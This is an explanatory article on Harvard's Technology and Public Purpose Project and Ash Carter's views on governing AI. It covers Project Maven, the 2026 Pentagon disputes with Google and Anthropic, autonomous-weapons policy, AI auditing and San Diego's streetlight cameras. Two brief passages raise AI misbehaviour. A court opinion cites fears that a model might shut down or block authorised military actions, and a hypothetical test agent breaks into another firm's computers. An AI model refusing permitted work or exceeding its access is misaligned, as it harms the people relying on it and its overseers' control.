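# Harvard's Technology and Public Purpose Project on governing AI, 2018–2022

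## The project and Ash Carter's case for companies and government working together

The Technology and Public Purpose (TAPP) Project was a research and fellowship programme at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a policy institute inside Harvard Kennedy School. Ash Carter, a physicist by training and US Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017, founded it in 2018 and led it until 2022. Its subjects included artificial intelligence (AI), social media, biotechnology, energy and work. *Technology and Public Purpose*, the Belfer Center's retrospective page, summarises the project's beliefs: technology will keep advancing, progress for some does not guarantee progress for all, and the resulting problems need both government regulation and industry self-governance.

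Laura Manley directed the project until August 2021, and Amritha Jayanti was its associate director, according to the Belfer Center's annual report for that year. Fellows produced much of the written work. In its notice for the April 2022 *Perspectives on Public Purpose* week, the centre described them as practitioners from government, industry and civil society who spend an academic year on field-based research. Others, such as the former US chief data scientist DJ Patil and the journalist Karen Hao, were non-resident fellows and kept their jobs elsewhere. The project also wrote technology factsheets for policymakers, ran a faculty working group in the Boston area and, from 2019, gave an award called the Tech Spotlight to technologies that the Belfer Center thought served the public well. Belfer papers carry a notice that the views in them are the author's alone, so Harvard has not endorsed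 the arguments below.

Carter died suddenly on 24 October 2022. Venky Narayanamurti and Eric Rosenbach took over as faculty directors the next month, and the Belfer Center wrote in its 2022 annual report that they planned to carry the project forward. The project held a conference in Carter's memory in May 2023, which Jayanti wrote up in the Belfer Center's *Summit Envisions a Future of Public Purpose-Driven Innovation* (2023). A final report on digital platforms, produced with the Kennedy School's Shorenstein Center, came out in July. The Belfer Center lists the project as no longer active from the summer of 2023.

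### The lecture of August 2018

Carter made the general case in the Ernest May Lecture to the Aspen Strategy Group, a gathering of foreign-policy specialists. In *Shaping Disruptive Technological Change for Public Good*, Carter (2018) argued that technological progress cannot be stopped but that people can steer it. Which technologies arrive first depends heavily on the mission that motivates and rewards the innovators, such as improving health, selling advertising or defending a country. Carter wanted companies to do part of the steering, so he preferred the phrase "public purpose" to "public policy", because "policy" suggests action by government alone.

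In November 2018 Carter cut the lecture down to a Belfer Center op-ed, *America Needs to Align Technology with a Public Purpose*. Both texts cover much more than AI, with history unifying the argument. Carter expected biology to develop as software had, with cheap shared laboratories opening the field to amateurs and venture capitalists who might not share the norms that come with public research money. He also asked the young engineers of driverless cars to use some of their inventiveness to help the "carless driver".

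Carter started out in subatomic physics, where the senior figures had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or had come just after it. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller were among his mentors. According to Carter, these physicists were proud of a weapon that had ended one world war and deterred another, but they knew it threatened human existence and worked to reduce the danger. Carter (2017) had already given two examples in *What I Learned from the People who Built the Atom Bomb*: reconnaissance satellites that could verify an arms treaty, and containment vessels that could hold in a radioactive leak. He thought the founders of the digital industry had instead inherited a distrust of government from the counterculture, and a faith that the public good would somehow emerge without it. He had more hope for the students he was meeting at Harvard and MIT.

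How much of this carries over to AI? The point about knowledge does. The people best placed to find out what an AI model gets wrong are largely the people who know how to build one, just as bomb physicists knew what a treaty inspector should look for. Beyond that the fit is looser, and Carter conceded one large difference himself. In the atomic age most technology of consequence arose in America, much of it within government, whereas today's is commercial and global. A physicist who moved from weapons to arms control was working on something that a few governments controlled and could limit by treaty. An AI researcher who turns to safety usually has an employer, and the employer has competitors. Verification is harder too, since a satellite can photograph a missile silo but a trained model is a file that its holder can copy. (The data centres that train the largest models are easier to spot.)

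The atomic scientists also argued more than the lecture suggests. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about seventy colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition did not reach him before the bombing. That generation of scientists set a precedent for protesting the use of one's work as well as for staying to help.

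Carter's longer comparison is with industrialisation. He argued that the move from farm to factory eventually made most people better off, but that it took decades, fed the rise of communism, crowded the poor into slums and failed in Russia. Where it succeeded, it needed social and political reform as well as markets and machines. In the United States, the Progressive movement and its allies brought in child-labour laws, compulsory schooling, boards of public health, regulation of food and medicines, and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, while journalists exposed abuses and workers formed unions. Carter argued that regulation also helped large-scale commerce to grow, because it gave people grounds to trust goods from strangers. A local craftsman's customers know who made what they buy, but someone who buys a tin from a distant factory does not, and will keep buying only if something else,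 such as minimum standards, justifies that trust.

That mechanism applies fairly well to AI. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can't inspect the training data, just as a shopper in 1900 couldn't inspect the cannery, so a company has a selfish reason to want rules. The comparison is weaker on timing, since Carter himself doubted that the present pace would allow decades of adjustment. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 came sixteen years after the Sherman Act, which is longer than Facebook had existed when Carter gave his lecture.

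Another difficulty, which Carter did not address, is that the unions and muckraking journalists on his list opposed the companies they helped to reform. Much of the list records conflict, which fits poorly with an argument for collaboration. Employees who organise against their employer's contracts would seem to belong on the list too.

### The Zuckerberg hearings and Congress's lost advisers

Carter thought Congress had just wasted a chance to begin its own round of reforms when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in April 2018 about the company's handling of user data. To show that the public already cared, Carter cited a Pew survey in which 91 per cent of Americans felt they had lost control of how others collect and use their personal data. Everybody seemed to accept that the answer was some mix of self-regulation and informed regulation. But the hearings, Carter said,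 "laid an egg". He said Zuckerberg's account of the company's ethics would suffice for one news cycle, and that members were less prepared than they had been when they questioned Carter himself about war and peace.

The members could have drawn proposals from history. American governments had regulated communications monopolies since Western Union's telegraph, and had broken up AT&T. Some economists held that a free service like Facebook cannot harm consumers in the sense antitrust law requires. Carter answered that Senator Sherman, and later Justices Brandeis and Douglas, had cared about the public good and concentrated private power as well as prices. He was wary of simply splitting Facebook up, because he feared the pieces would compete for the lowest common denominator. He preferred to let users choose among feeds run by different algorithms.

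Carter thought members of Congress had lacked the help of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), where he had once worked. OTA advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Before a hearing like Zuckerberg's, Carter said, OTA would have consulted Facebook, its rivals, engineers, lawyers and lobbyists, and then set out options.

The TAPP team addressed this question in the Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a September 2019 report that draws on interviews, surveys and focus groups with more than 140 people, including former members of Congress, staff, scientists and lobbyists. The team found that Congress received plenty of advice but had little capacity to absorb it. Congress had let its committees and support agencies decline, and it paid too little to keep experienced staff. Manley said in the Harvard Gazette's *New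 report urges Congress to close its growing tech gap* (2019) that outside advice was often biased, late or too vague about the policy question at hand. The team recommended a new support body for science and technology, which would offer options and leave the choice to members. It also recommended more technically trained staff in members' offices and committees, a larger budget for Congress, and shorter, better-timed briefings from outside experts.

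The team cited OTA's record as evidence that such a body can save more money than it costs. At its height OTA had about 200 staff, and it released some 750 studies without making explicit policy recommendations. The team's main example is synthetic fuel. President Jimmy Carter's administration had proposed $86 billion for making fuel from coal. In 1982 OTA concluded that synthetic fuels were a less certain way to cut oil imports than other options, and Congress then cut more than $60 billion from the plan, over 2,000 times OTA's budget in its last year. The team credits OTA with the whole saving. That is too much credit, because oil prices fell during the 1980s and would have weakened the case for synthetic fuel anyway.

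OTA's closure is also evidence against the idea that expertise was what Congress lacked. According to the TAPP team, OTA had never lost its reputation for partisanship, it served fewer customers than its sister agencies, and legislators wanted a cut that they could advertise. Mike Miesen and Manley returned to the subject in a June 2021 playbook on technology assessment, a later report in the Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress* series. They wrote that nobody can know whether the next 25 years of legislation would have looked different if OTA had survived, because the political forces that closed it would still have been at work.

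Congress has partly filled the gap left by OTA. Its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, has built up technology assessment since 2002 and set up a dedicated team, which had about 70 staff by the TAPP researchers' 2019 count. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) records that a review by the National Academy of Public Administration advised strengthening the existing agencies and adding a science adviser's office, but did not evaluate reviving OTA. Some people still want the old office back. An essay on the history site Bunk, thirty years after the closure, presents a scenario in which in-house experts warn Congress about generative AI before ChatGPT appears. Such experts might well have done so, and better briefing would surely have improved the questions to Zuckerberg. But passing a law takes votes, and OTA itself closed because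 it no longer had enough votes in Congress.

### Project Maven

Google was the hardest case for Carter's appeal to technologists. It had a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that uses machine learning to recognise objects in drone imagery. In April 2018 employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter arguing that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed when the letter became public, and the number later reached about 4,000. Google gave in to the protesters in June, two months before Carter addressed them, announcing that it would not renew the contract and publishing AI principles that ruled out weapons.

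He told them to reconsider. The lecture has three replies and the op-ed on the Belfer Center's site adds another.

Carter first argued that the Pentagon had rules Maven must follow, including Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, which he had issued himself. The directive answers the fear that machines will kill without a human decision. It does much less to answer an engineer who objects to drone strikes that humans order, and Maven's job was to help human analysts read the footage. The directive is also the department's own policy, so a later secretary can change it.

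The reply that follows most naturally from the lecture is that nobody could steer the Pentagon better than Google's engineers, because they know the technology. Carter said they should be like the atomic scientists and help find solutions instead of sitting on the sidelines. He had some standing to promise them that the Pentagon would listen. As defense secretary he had opened a Pentagon outpost in Silicon Valley, brought technologists in for short tours of duty and set up an advisory board under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. But the promise depended on the department continuing to want the advice.

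Carter then said that Google worked in China, where no boundary separates such work from work for the People's Liberation Army. This has some force as a charge of inconsistency against the company, but less against its employees, many of whom were protesting in the month of the lecture against Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for the Chinese market. Also, if both kinds of work are wrong, doing one does not excuse the other.

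The op-ed adds that the work defends "our fellow citizens and common values". This may be reason enough for an American who trusts the government in power, but not all of Google's AI staff are American, and it gives the others little reason to agree.

The protesters had raised an objection that none of the four replies fully answers. Google's managers had assured staff that the Maven software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The protesters replied in their letter that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. A supplier can shape a tool before delivery but has little say over its use afterwards. If that is right, engineers who join a project to influence how the military uses AI lose that influence just when it matters, and the only safeguards left are the law and the Pentagon's own rules. Carter, who had written one of those rules, trusted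 them, but the employees were being asked to trust every future defense secretary as well.

### Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

Google has since come round to Carter's position. It removed the language on weapons from its AI principles in 2025, won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplied its Gemini models to military staff, according to The Next Web. In April 2026, while Google was negotiating to put Gemini on classified systems, employees protested by letter, as they had in 2018. More than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). This time Google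 signed anyway, and on 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC investigation, reports that the deal lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The contract adds that the Pentagon may not use them for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Read literally, this allows both uses if there is suitable oversight. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process and holds them to its acceptable-use policy and AI principles, which still promise human oversight and respect for international law. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned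 in October from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that Google appeared to have no right to control or veto what the Pentagon does with its AI, and seemed to know little about how it is deployed. This is the repurposing objection of 2018, which is harder to answer on classified networks because outsiders cannot see how the models are used.

Other staff have left over the same contracts. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that a Google director left in June. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, an Italian engineer in London who had joined DeepMind to work on routing power through electricity grids and who objected to its work for the US and Israeli militaries. Alex Turner's case is closer to what Carter had in mind. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner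 describes trying to change the Pentagon deal from within by lobbying senior colleagues and drafting a framework, which nobody evaluated. By Turner's account, management said Google would not cave, and then Google quietly signed. One person's account proves little about whether insiders can change a company's decisions, but it does suggest that they need leverage. The 2018 protesters, who were several times more numerous, had more of it.

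Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to control their use by contract. It had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which was followed by an order to remove it from the department's systems within 180 days. These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

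Two courts have since disagreed about it, under different statutes. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, cited the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. He also found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block actions the department considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

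Carter's argument does not clearly favour either Anthropic or the Pentagon. Anthropic did what he had asked of Google's staff when it worked with the military and used its knowledge of the technology to press for limits. The Pentagon treated those limits as a threat. But Carter had also quoted Justice Douglas on the danger of private hands holding power that only a government of the people should have, and a company that decides which lawful military operations its software will support has some of that power. Carter could avoid choosing between these positions in 2018 because he pictured a department that restrained itself and welcomed advice. When the secretary insists on every lawful use, a company that works with the department has only as much influence as the department allows.

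The case is still open. In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that the decision would expose US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Writing on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take up the case, since it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

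## Responsibility for decisions made with AI

When Carter wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, he imagined a press conference the morning after an airstrike had killed innocent people, at which he would tell reporters that the machine did it. In the 2018 lecture, he said he would be "crucified" for that answer. He said the same would happen to a designer who could not explain why a driverless car had killed a pedestrian, because judges will accept only an accounting of human responsibility. *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Carter, 2022), published in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, repeats the press conference story and calls the excuse "unacceptable and immoral".

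Few people would disagree, but the scene leaves open what the secretary should be able to say instead. He might say that an officer chose the target, or that the department had designed and tested the weapon with care and that named officials had approved it. Carter insisted in 2018 that a person must make the decision, but by 2022 he was relying mostly on careful design, testing and approval.

### Two accounts of Directive 3000.09

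In the lecture, Carter dated the directive to "2013 or 2014" and said it required a human decision for every system that executes or assists the use of lethal force, with "no literal autonomy". In the essay, he quoted the directive and pointed out that it does not contain the phrase "man in the loop". Requiring a man in the loop, he wrote, would be "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible", because the machine is meant to work faster than people and often out of contact with them. He still said that the Pentagon would not use "truly autonomous" systems to kill, but he did not define the term.

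The text of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Carter signed on 21 November 2012, supports the later account. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected, although software may find, track and rank them, time the shot and guide the missile.

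Semi-autonomous weapons go through the department's ordinary approval procedures. So do autonomous weapons that defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against very fast or massed attacks, as long as a human supervises them and they do not select people as targets. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve nearly every other autonomous weapon that applies lethal force, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive therefore does not ban weapons that pick out and kill people on their own.

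Carter's argument against "man in the loop" is weaker than his reading of the directive. His example was an anti-aircraft missile that steers itself to its target using a camera or radar in its nose. A person could not take part in the steering but did choose the target aircraft, which is why the directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous. People who ask for a human in the loop usually mean that a human should choose the target, and the missile does not show that this is infeasible. The vocabulary is still a problem. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

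The senior review may also have had little practical effect. In 2019, seven years after Carter signed the directive, a spokesperson told the news site Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the department had granted waivers. The deputy secretary can waive most of the requirements in cases of urgent military need.

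The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive and kept its sentence on human judgment almost word for word. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, called the new version the first major update since 2012. It adds the department's ethical principles for AI, under which personnel remain responsible for developing and using AI and must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also exempts more kinds of defensive weapons from senior review, such as human-supervised ones that protect uncrewed vehicles and fire only at objects.

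"Appropriate" remains undefined. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the phrase recognises the value of human judgment, which it considers essential for complying with the laws of war, but criticised the department for missing a chance to clarify the ambiguities of 2012. A commander who checks every target and one who approves an area and a two-hour window and lets the weapon select the targets have both exercised judgment. There is a good reason for this flexibility, since a ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to decide and the planners of a strike on a house may have days. But it also means that both commanders could truthfully say at Carter's press conference that they had followed the rules.

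On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an incident, hoping that the host country would then restrict American bases or flights.

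*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the Pentagon treat the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap in Carter's original scheme, which counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person approves the target that software recommends, however little time the person had to think. An officer who approves one recommendation every 20 seconds is making the decisions in the sense Carter meant in 2018, but could hardly explain any of them afterward.

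Congress may write some of this into law, which would make it harder for a later secretary to undo. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing. Like the directive, the bill refers to human judgment without specifying what that would involve.

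### From transparent algorithms to checked ones

Carter changed his position on transparency in the same way. In 2018 he considered transparency and accountability the key issues for AI designers. Some designers said that nobody could trace how their systems reached a recommendation. Carter replied that in almost four decades of technology projects, he had often heard engineers call a feature too difficult when they had not bothered to include it. He said that if designers wanted people to adopt their algorithms, they needed to make them "transparently accountable", changing the design if necessary.

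Carter repeated the demand on 23 January 2019 at a TAPP Project event described in the Belfer Center's *Responsible AI*. He asked for transparency as a design criterion, so that people could explain what an AI system does in ethical terms. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, said that making AI ethical would take law, markets, technical architecture and social norms together. But the three technologists on the panel agreed that people understand technology less and less as it grows more complex. One of them, Danny Hillis, said that people had once understood their tools but not nature, and that the reverse was now true.

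By 2022 Carter had moved close to the panel's view. He wrote that AI systems make so many tiny calculations that literal transparency is "completely impractical" as a starting point for accountability. It is usually impossible to retrace the steps that led to an inference, and there is no single author to question, because many engineers in many places write such software over many years. Carter did not mention that he had once demanded this kind of transparency. He kept his old retort to engineers who say that something can't be done, but he now applied it to building ethics into a design rather than making the design traceable.

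He may have conceded slightly too much. The Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, which makes sense if an explanation can be useful without covering every calculation. Researchers have also made progress in understanding the calculations themselves. A single neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, is often hard to label because it responds to several unrelated concepts. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, can break the activity of many neurons down into features that more often stand for one concept each. Researchers are still far from being able to tell a judge why a model recommended a particular target, because the recommendation depends on how a great many features act together.

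### Carter's method, applied to a lender

The essay proposes checks on an AI system's algorithms, data and applications in place of literal transparency. A bank might buy a model that uses loan applications to predict who will repay, then reject anyone predicted to default.

Carter's last topic was applications, which determine how much of the rest is needed. Advertisers can tolerate showing a product to the wrong person. Carter wanted much more scrutiny for national security, policing, health care, autonomous vehicles, parts of political life, and fairness in credit, housing and employment. He put commerce and some of finance in between, because mistakes there mostly cost money and companies can price them in. The bank's model belongs in both the middle group and the group needing the most scrutiny. When a borrower defaults, the bank loses money, so it will check for these errors without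 outside pressure, and it can raise its interest rates to cover the loss. When the model turns away someone who would have repaid, the applicant bears most of the harm and the bank may never find out, so it has less reason to check.

**Algorithms.** Carter's first proposal was to make ethics a design requirement from the start. Buyers could refuse software that fails the requirement, or consider ethics when they compare bids. He also wanted the government to fund basic research on ethical algorithms because he expected companies to underinvest "until some terrible wrong occurs".

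But a purchase requirement has to be specific, and this is difficult for the bank. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two towns, and 800 would repay in Northtown and 600 in Southtown. The model's predictions are equally reliable in both towns, in that 90 per cent of the people it accepts repay and 40 per cent of those it rejects would have repaid.

| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 400 |
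| Accepted and repay | 720 | 360 |
| Rejected | 200 | 600 |
| Rejected but would have repaid | 80 | 240 |
| Share of good payers rejected | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |

A reliable borrower in Southtown is four times as likely to be turned away as one in the other town. The bank could lower its standard for Southtown, but then an acceptance would no longer mean the same thing in both places. As long as the towns repay at different rates, an imperfect model cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness. Carter was probably right that engineers will meet an ethical requirement if customers insist on it, but someone has to choose the requirement, and his essay gives no method for choosing it. He wrote that nobody had yet found a qualitatively new ethical quandary in AI, and this conflict isn't new either, but engineering does not resolve it.

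Carter next proposed controlling the design process, using the safeguards on nuclear weapons as his model. The weapons have coded locks, and two people with the same specialist qualification must be present whenever anyone handles, moves or repairs one. Even as defense secretary, Carter was not allowed to be alone with a nuclear weapon. In the 1990s he had run the Pentagon programme that helped post-Soviet militaries secure their arsenals, and he was impressed by how well this mixture of design and procedure had survived the collapse of a state. At the bank, an equally qualified second team would have to sign off every change to the model. This would catch carelessness and sabotage. It would do less about a mistake that both teams learned in the same training, and the teams might not agree on what a safe model is, as people guarding a bomb agree on what a safe bomb is.

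Carter's example of a failed review was the Boeing 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, although Carter said an established design rule called for two. He blamed the Federal Aviation Administration for not checking the changes to the older 737 thoroughly enough. But the agency had delegated much of that checking to Boeing employees, who were well qualified but worked for the company that wanted the plane approved. The case suggests that Carter should have asked for checkers who were independent as well as "qualified".

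Independent checkers need access to products whose workings vendors don't want to reveal. Carter proposed industry-wide standards, with government involved in certifying that products meet them, since regulators already handle the secrets of competing companies. He compared this to testing vaccines before release. The bank would then see a certificate instead of the model's inner workings. The applicant would see neither, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants rejected by American lenders to the specific reasons. The bank could meet that duty by finding out which changes to the application would have reversed the decision, or by using a simple points system that anyone can read. Such literal transparency may be quite practical for a loan decision based on a few dozen facts.

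Finally, a "checking AI" could test another AI system by running it many times and looking for oddities in its outputs, without anyone having to unpack the calculations. Carter thought this would also keep audits from delaying deployment. At the bank, the checker could submit a million invented applications in pairs that differ only in postcode, and flag the pairs with different results. He called such a search "exhaustive", which is too optimistic. A form with 20 questions and ten possible answers to each allows 10^20 different applications, so the checker can only sample them, and it will miss faults in areas nobody thought to test.

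The first step in what Carter called an ethical audit is to establish where the data came from and how its owner got it. He thought that nobody can promise true anonymity, because AI can nearly always be used to identify the person a record belongs to, and combining two "anonymous" databases raises the risk in surprising ways. Few people understand what they are agreeing to when they consent to the use of their data, and Carter argued that a company that abuses personal data should not escape responsibility by pointing to its victims' supposedly informed consent. By that standard, a bank that buys shopping records to train its model could not defend itself by pointing to a box that customers had ticked on a supermarket's website.

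To protect privacy, he recommended differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau uses and which he described as mixing fake data with true data in a measured way. In a simple version, the bank asks past borrowers whether they have ever missed a rent payment, and each borrower tosses a coin in private. They tell the truth if it lands heads, and otherwise toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has missed a payment says "yes" three quarters of the time, and someone who hasn't says "yes" a quarter of the time, so no single answer proves whether a borrower has missed one. But if 30 per cent of answers are "yes", the bank can work out that about 10 per cent of borrowers have missed a payment (0.25 + 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.3).

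The general definition puts a limit on how much one person's data can affect the result. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results S,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S).

In the coin example e^ε is 3, because a person whose true answer is "yes" is three times as likely to say "yes" as a person whose true answer is "no". A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. The noise matters most for small groups, which an auditor looking for bias most needs to see clearly. The method also protects only the people in the training data, since the bank has to know a new applicant's real income.

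The rest of the audit covers the training data, the data the system processes in use, and the match between them. Carter saw no substitute for a person with "a skeptical eye" who asks whether the data are outdated or unrepresentative, whether minorities are properly represented, and how people originally labelled the data. AI can help with the checklist, and the auditors should document their work, use several qualified checkers, and test by sampling and simulation. The bank's problem is the match between the two sets of data. It has repayment records only for people it lent to in the past, but the model will assess everyone who applies. If earlier loan officers turned down nearly everyone from Southtown, the training data contain few Southtown borrowers, and those few were unusually strong candidates, so the model could learn very little about the people it will reject, even if every record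 is accurate.

### Who answers when the checks fail

Carter concluded that "occasional tragic outcomes are defensible" if an organisation has used these techniques with care. He also expected a controlled design process to reduce innovators' liability, at least partly, and thought it unreasonable to blame the final vendor or user unless someone could show negligence. At his press conference, the secretary can no longer say that the machine did it, but he can say that the department followed its procedures. That answer is better because it can be checked and encourages organisations to do the checking. But if every team did its own part correctly, it can also leave no one to answer for a tragedy. The paired sign-offs would at least produce a list of names, though Carter's essay does not say which of those people should answer publicly.

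The method is harder to apply to an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. Suppose a company is testing an agent and it breaks into another firm's computers. "The machine did it" would be close to a literal description of the event, but Carter would not have accepted it as an excuse. Under his later standard, blame would depend on the care the company had taken beforehand. His essay does not cover harm that happens during testing. His method relies on testing to find dangerous faults before a system can hurt anyone. That works for a credit model that only produces scores, but an agent that can reach other people's computers may do damage before the testing is finished.

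## Facial recognition and surveillance in city streets

Carter put policing among the uses of AI that need the closest ethical scrutiny, and his checks would help a police force find out whether its software works properly. Rebecca Williams, a TAPP fellow in 2020–21 with training in law and city planning, asked whether a city should install such a system at all, and who should decide. She answered in *Whose Streets?*, an August 2021 Belfer Center report on "smart city" technology (the sensors, cameras and data systems that a city installs in public space). Facial recognition, software that compares images of faces to verify or find out who someone is, is one of the report's many examples and comes up throughout.

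The research began with Toronto, where Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs had proposed a waterfront district full of sensors. In *Introducing*, an October 2020 Belfer Center blog post, Williams recalled worrying before the proposal that smart city products would under-deliver at the taxpayer's expense. Toronto made Williams ask what would happen if vendors could do what they claimed. Georgetown Law had already published a study of how American police used facial recognition, and Williams wanted something similar for cities, but focused on who pays for these systems and what harm they can do rather than on any one technology. Williams talked to experts and activists, read privacy and data-sharing policies, asked the blog's readers for comments, and gathered incidents from the work of journalists and scholars, but did not survey a sample of cities.

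The report concentrates on cameras, location trackers and sensors whose data can identify someone. A face can identify a person directly, while a licence plate or seemingly anonymous data can do so when combined with other records. If a scooter trip starts at a protest and ends at a house, anyone who knows who lives there can guess who was protesting. Facial recognition makes an ordinary camera far more revealing. Williams noted that the software became twenty times better at finding a person among millions of photos between 2014 and 2018, so people can no longer assume they are anonymous in the street.

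Williams's central claim is that all smart city technology "trends toward corporate and state surveillance". Taken literally, this is too strong, and the report itself includes exceptions. A rain gauge cannot identify anyone, and a city can often use a motion detector instead of a camera. The claim is more plausible for devices that collect identifying data, and the report opens with one of them.

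### The San Diego streetlights

In December 2016 San Diego decided to fit 8,000 street lamps with LEDs and install 4,200 sensors, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Draft Procedure 3.33 Smart Streetlights Investigations*. The city expected to save money and gain planning data, such as traffic and parking patterns. Cities Today reported that the project would cost about $30 million, a third of it for the sensors, and that the city would pay this off over thirteen years from its energy savings.

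Goodman and Paul (2020), in *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance*, argued that anyone who read the city's streetlamp contract closely could have foreseen what followed. The contract gave the vendor, a General Electric subsidiary, ownership of all processed data, and it made video cameras likely. The city council approved it without asking about surveillance. Even the police took well over a year to realise that the lamps held cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras. Detectives first used the footage in 2018, in a murder case. A year later they had viewed it in more than 140 investigations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego police ramp up use of streetlamp cameras to crack cases* (2019).

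During the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, in late May and early June 2020, investigators searched the streetlight footage at least 35 times in five days, according to records obtained by the news site Voice of San Diego. They were mostly looking for evidence of vandalism, looting and people throwing things at police or passing vehicles. In one case, plainclothes officers had driven a woman away in an unmarked van after she allegedly swung a cardboard sign at a policeman on a motorcycle, and the investigator noted that the footage didn't help.

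Williams correctly wrote that the police had obtained footage of protesters, but the records describe searches for evidence of particular offences, not live monitoring of a crowd. The streetlights also did not use facial recognition, according to the San Diego City Attorney's *10 Things You Should Know About Smart Streetlights* (2020). San Francisco is a better example of what Williams feared. Police there had live access to hundreds of a business district's cameras during the protests and also took a bulk copy of footage, according to records obtained by the digital-rights group EFF. Still, nobody deciding whether to march in San Diego could have known how the police would use the cameras, and by then the police had expanded the range of crimes they considered serious enough to justify checking the footage.

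The mayor ordered the cameras off in September 2020, but the city could not cut their power without turning off the lights, and the vendor would not fix the problem until the city had met its financial commitments. The city said it could at least no longer access the data. In November the council voted unanimously for a surveillance technology ordinance and a privacy advisory board.

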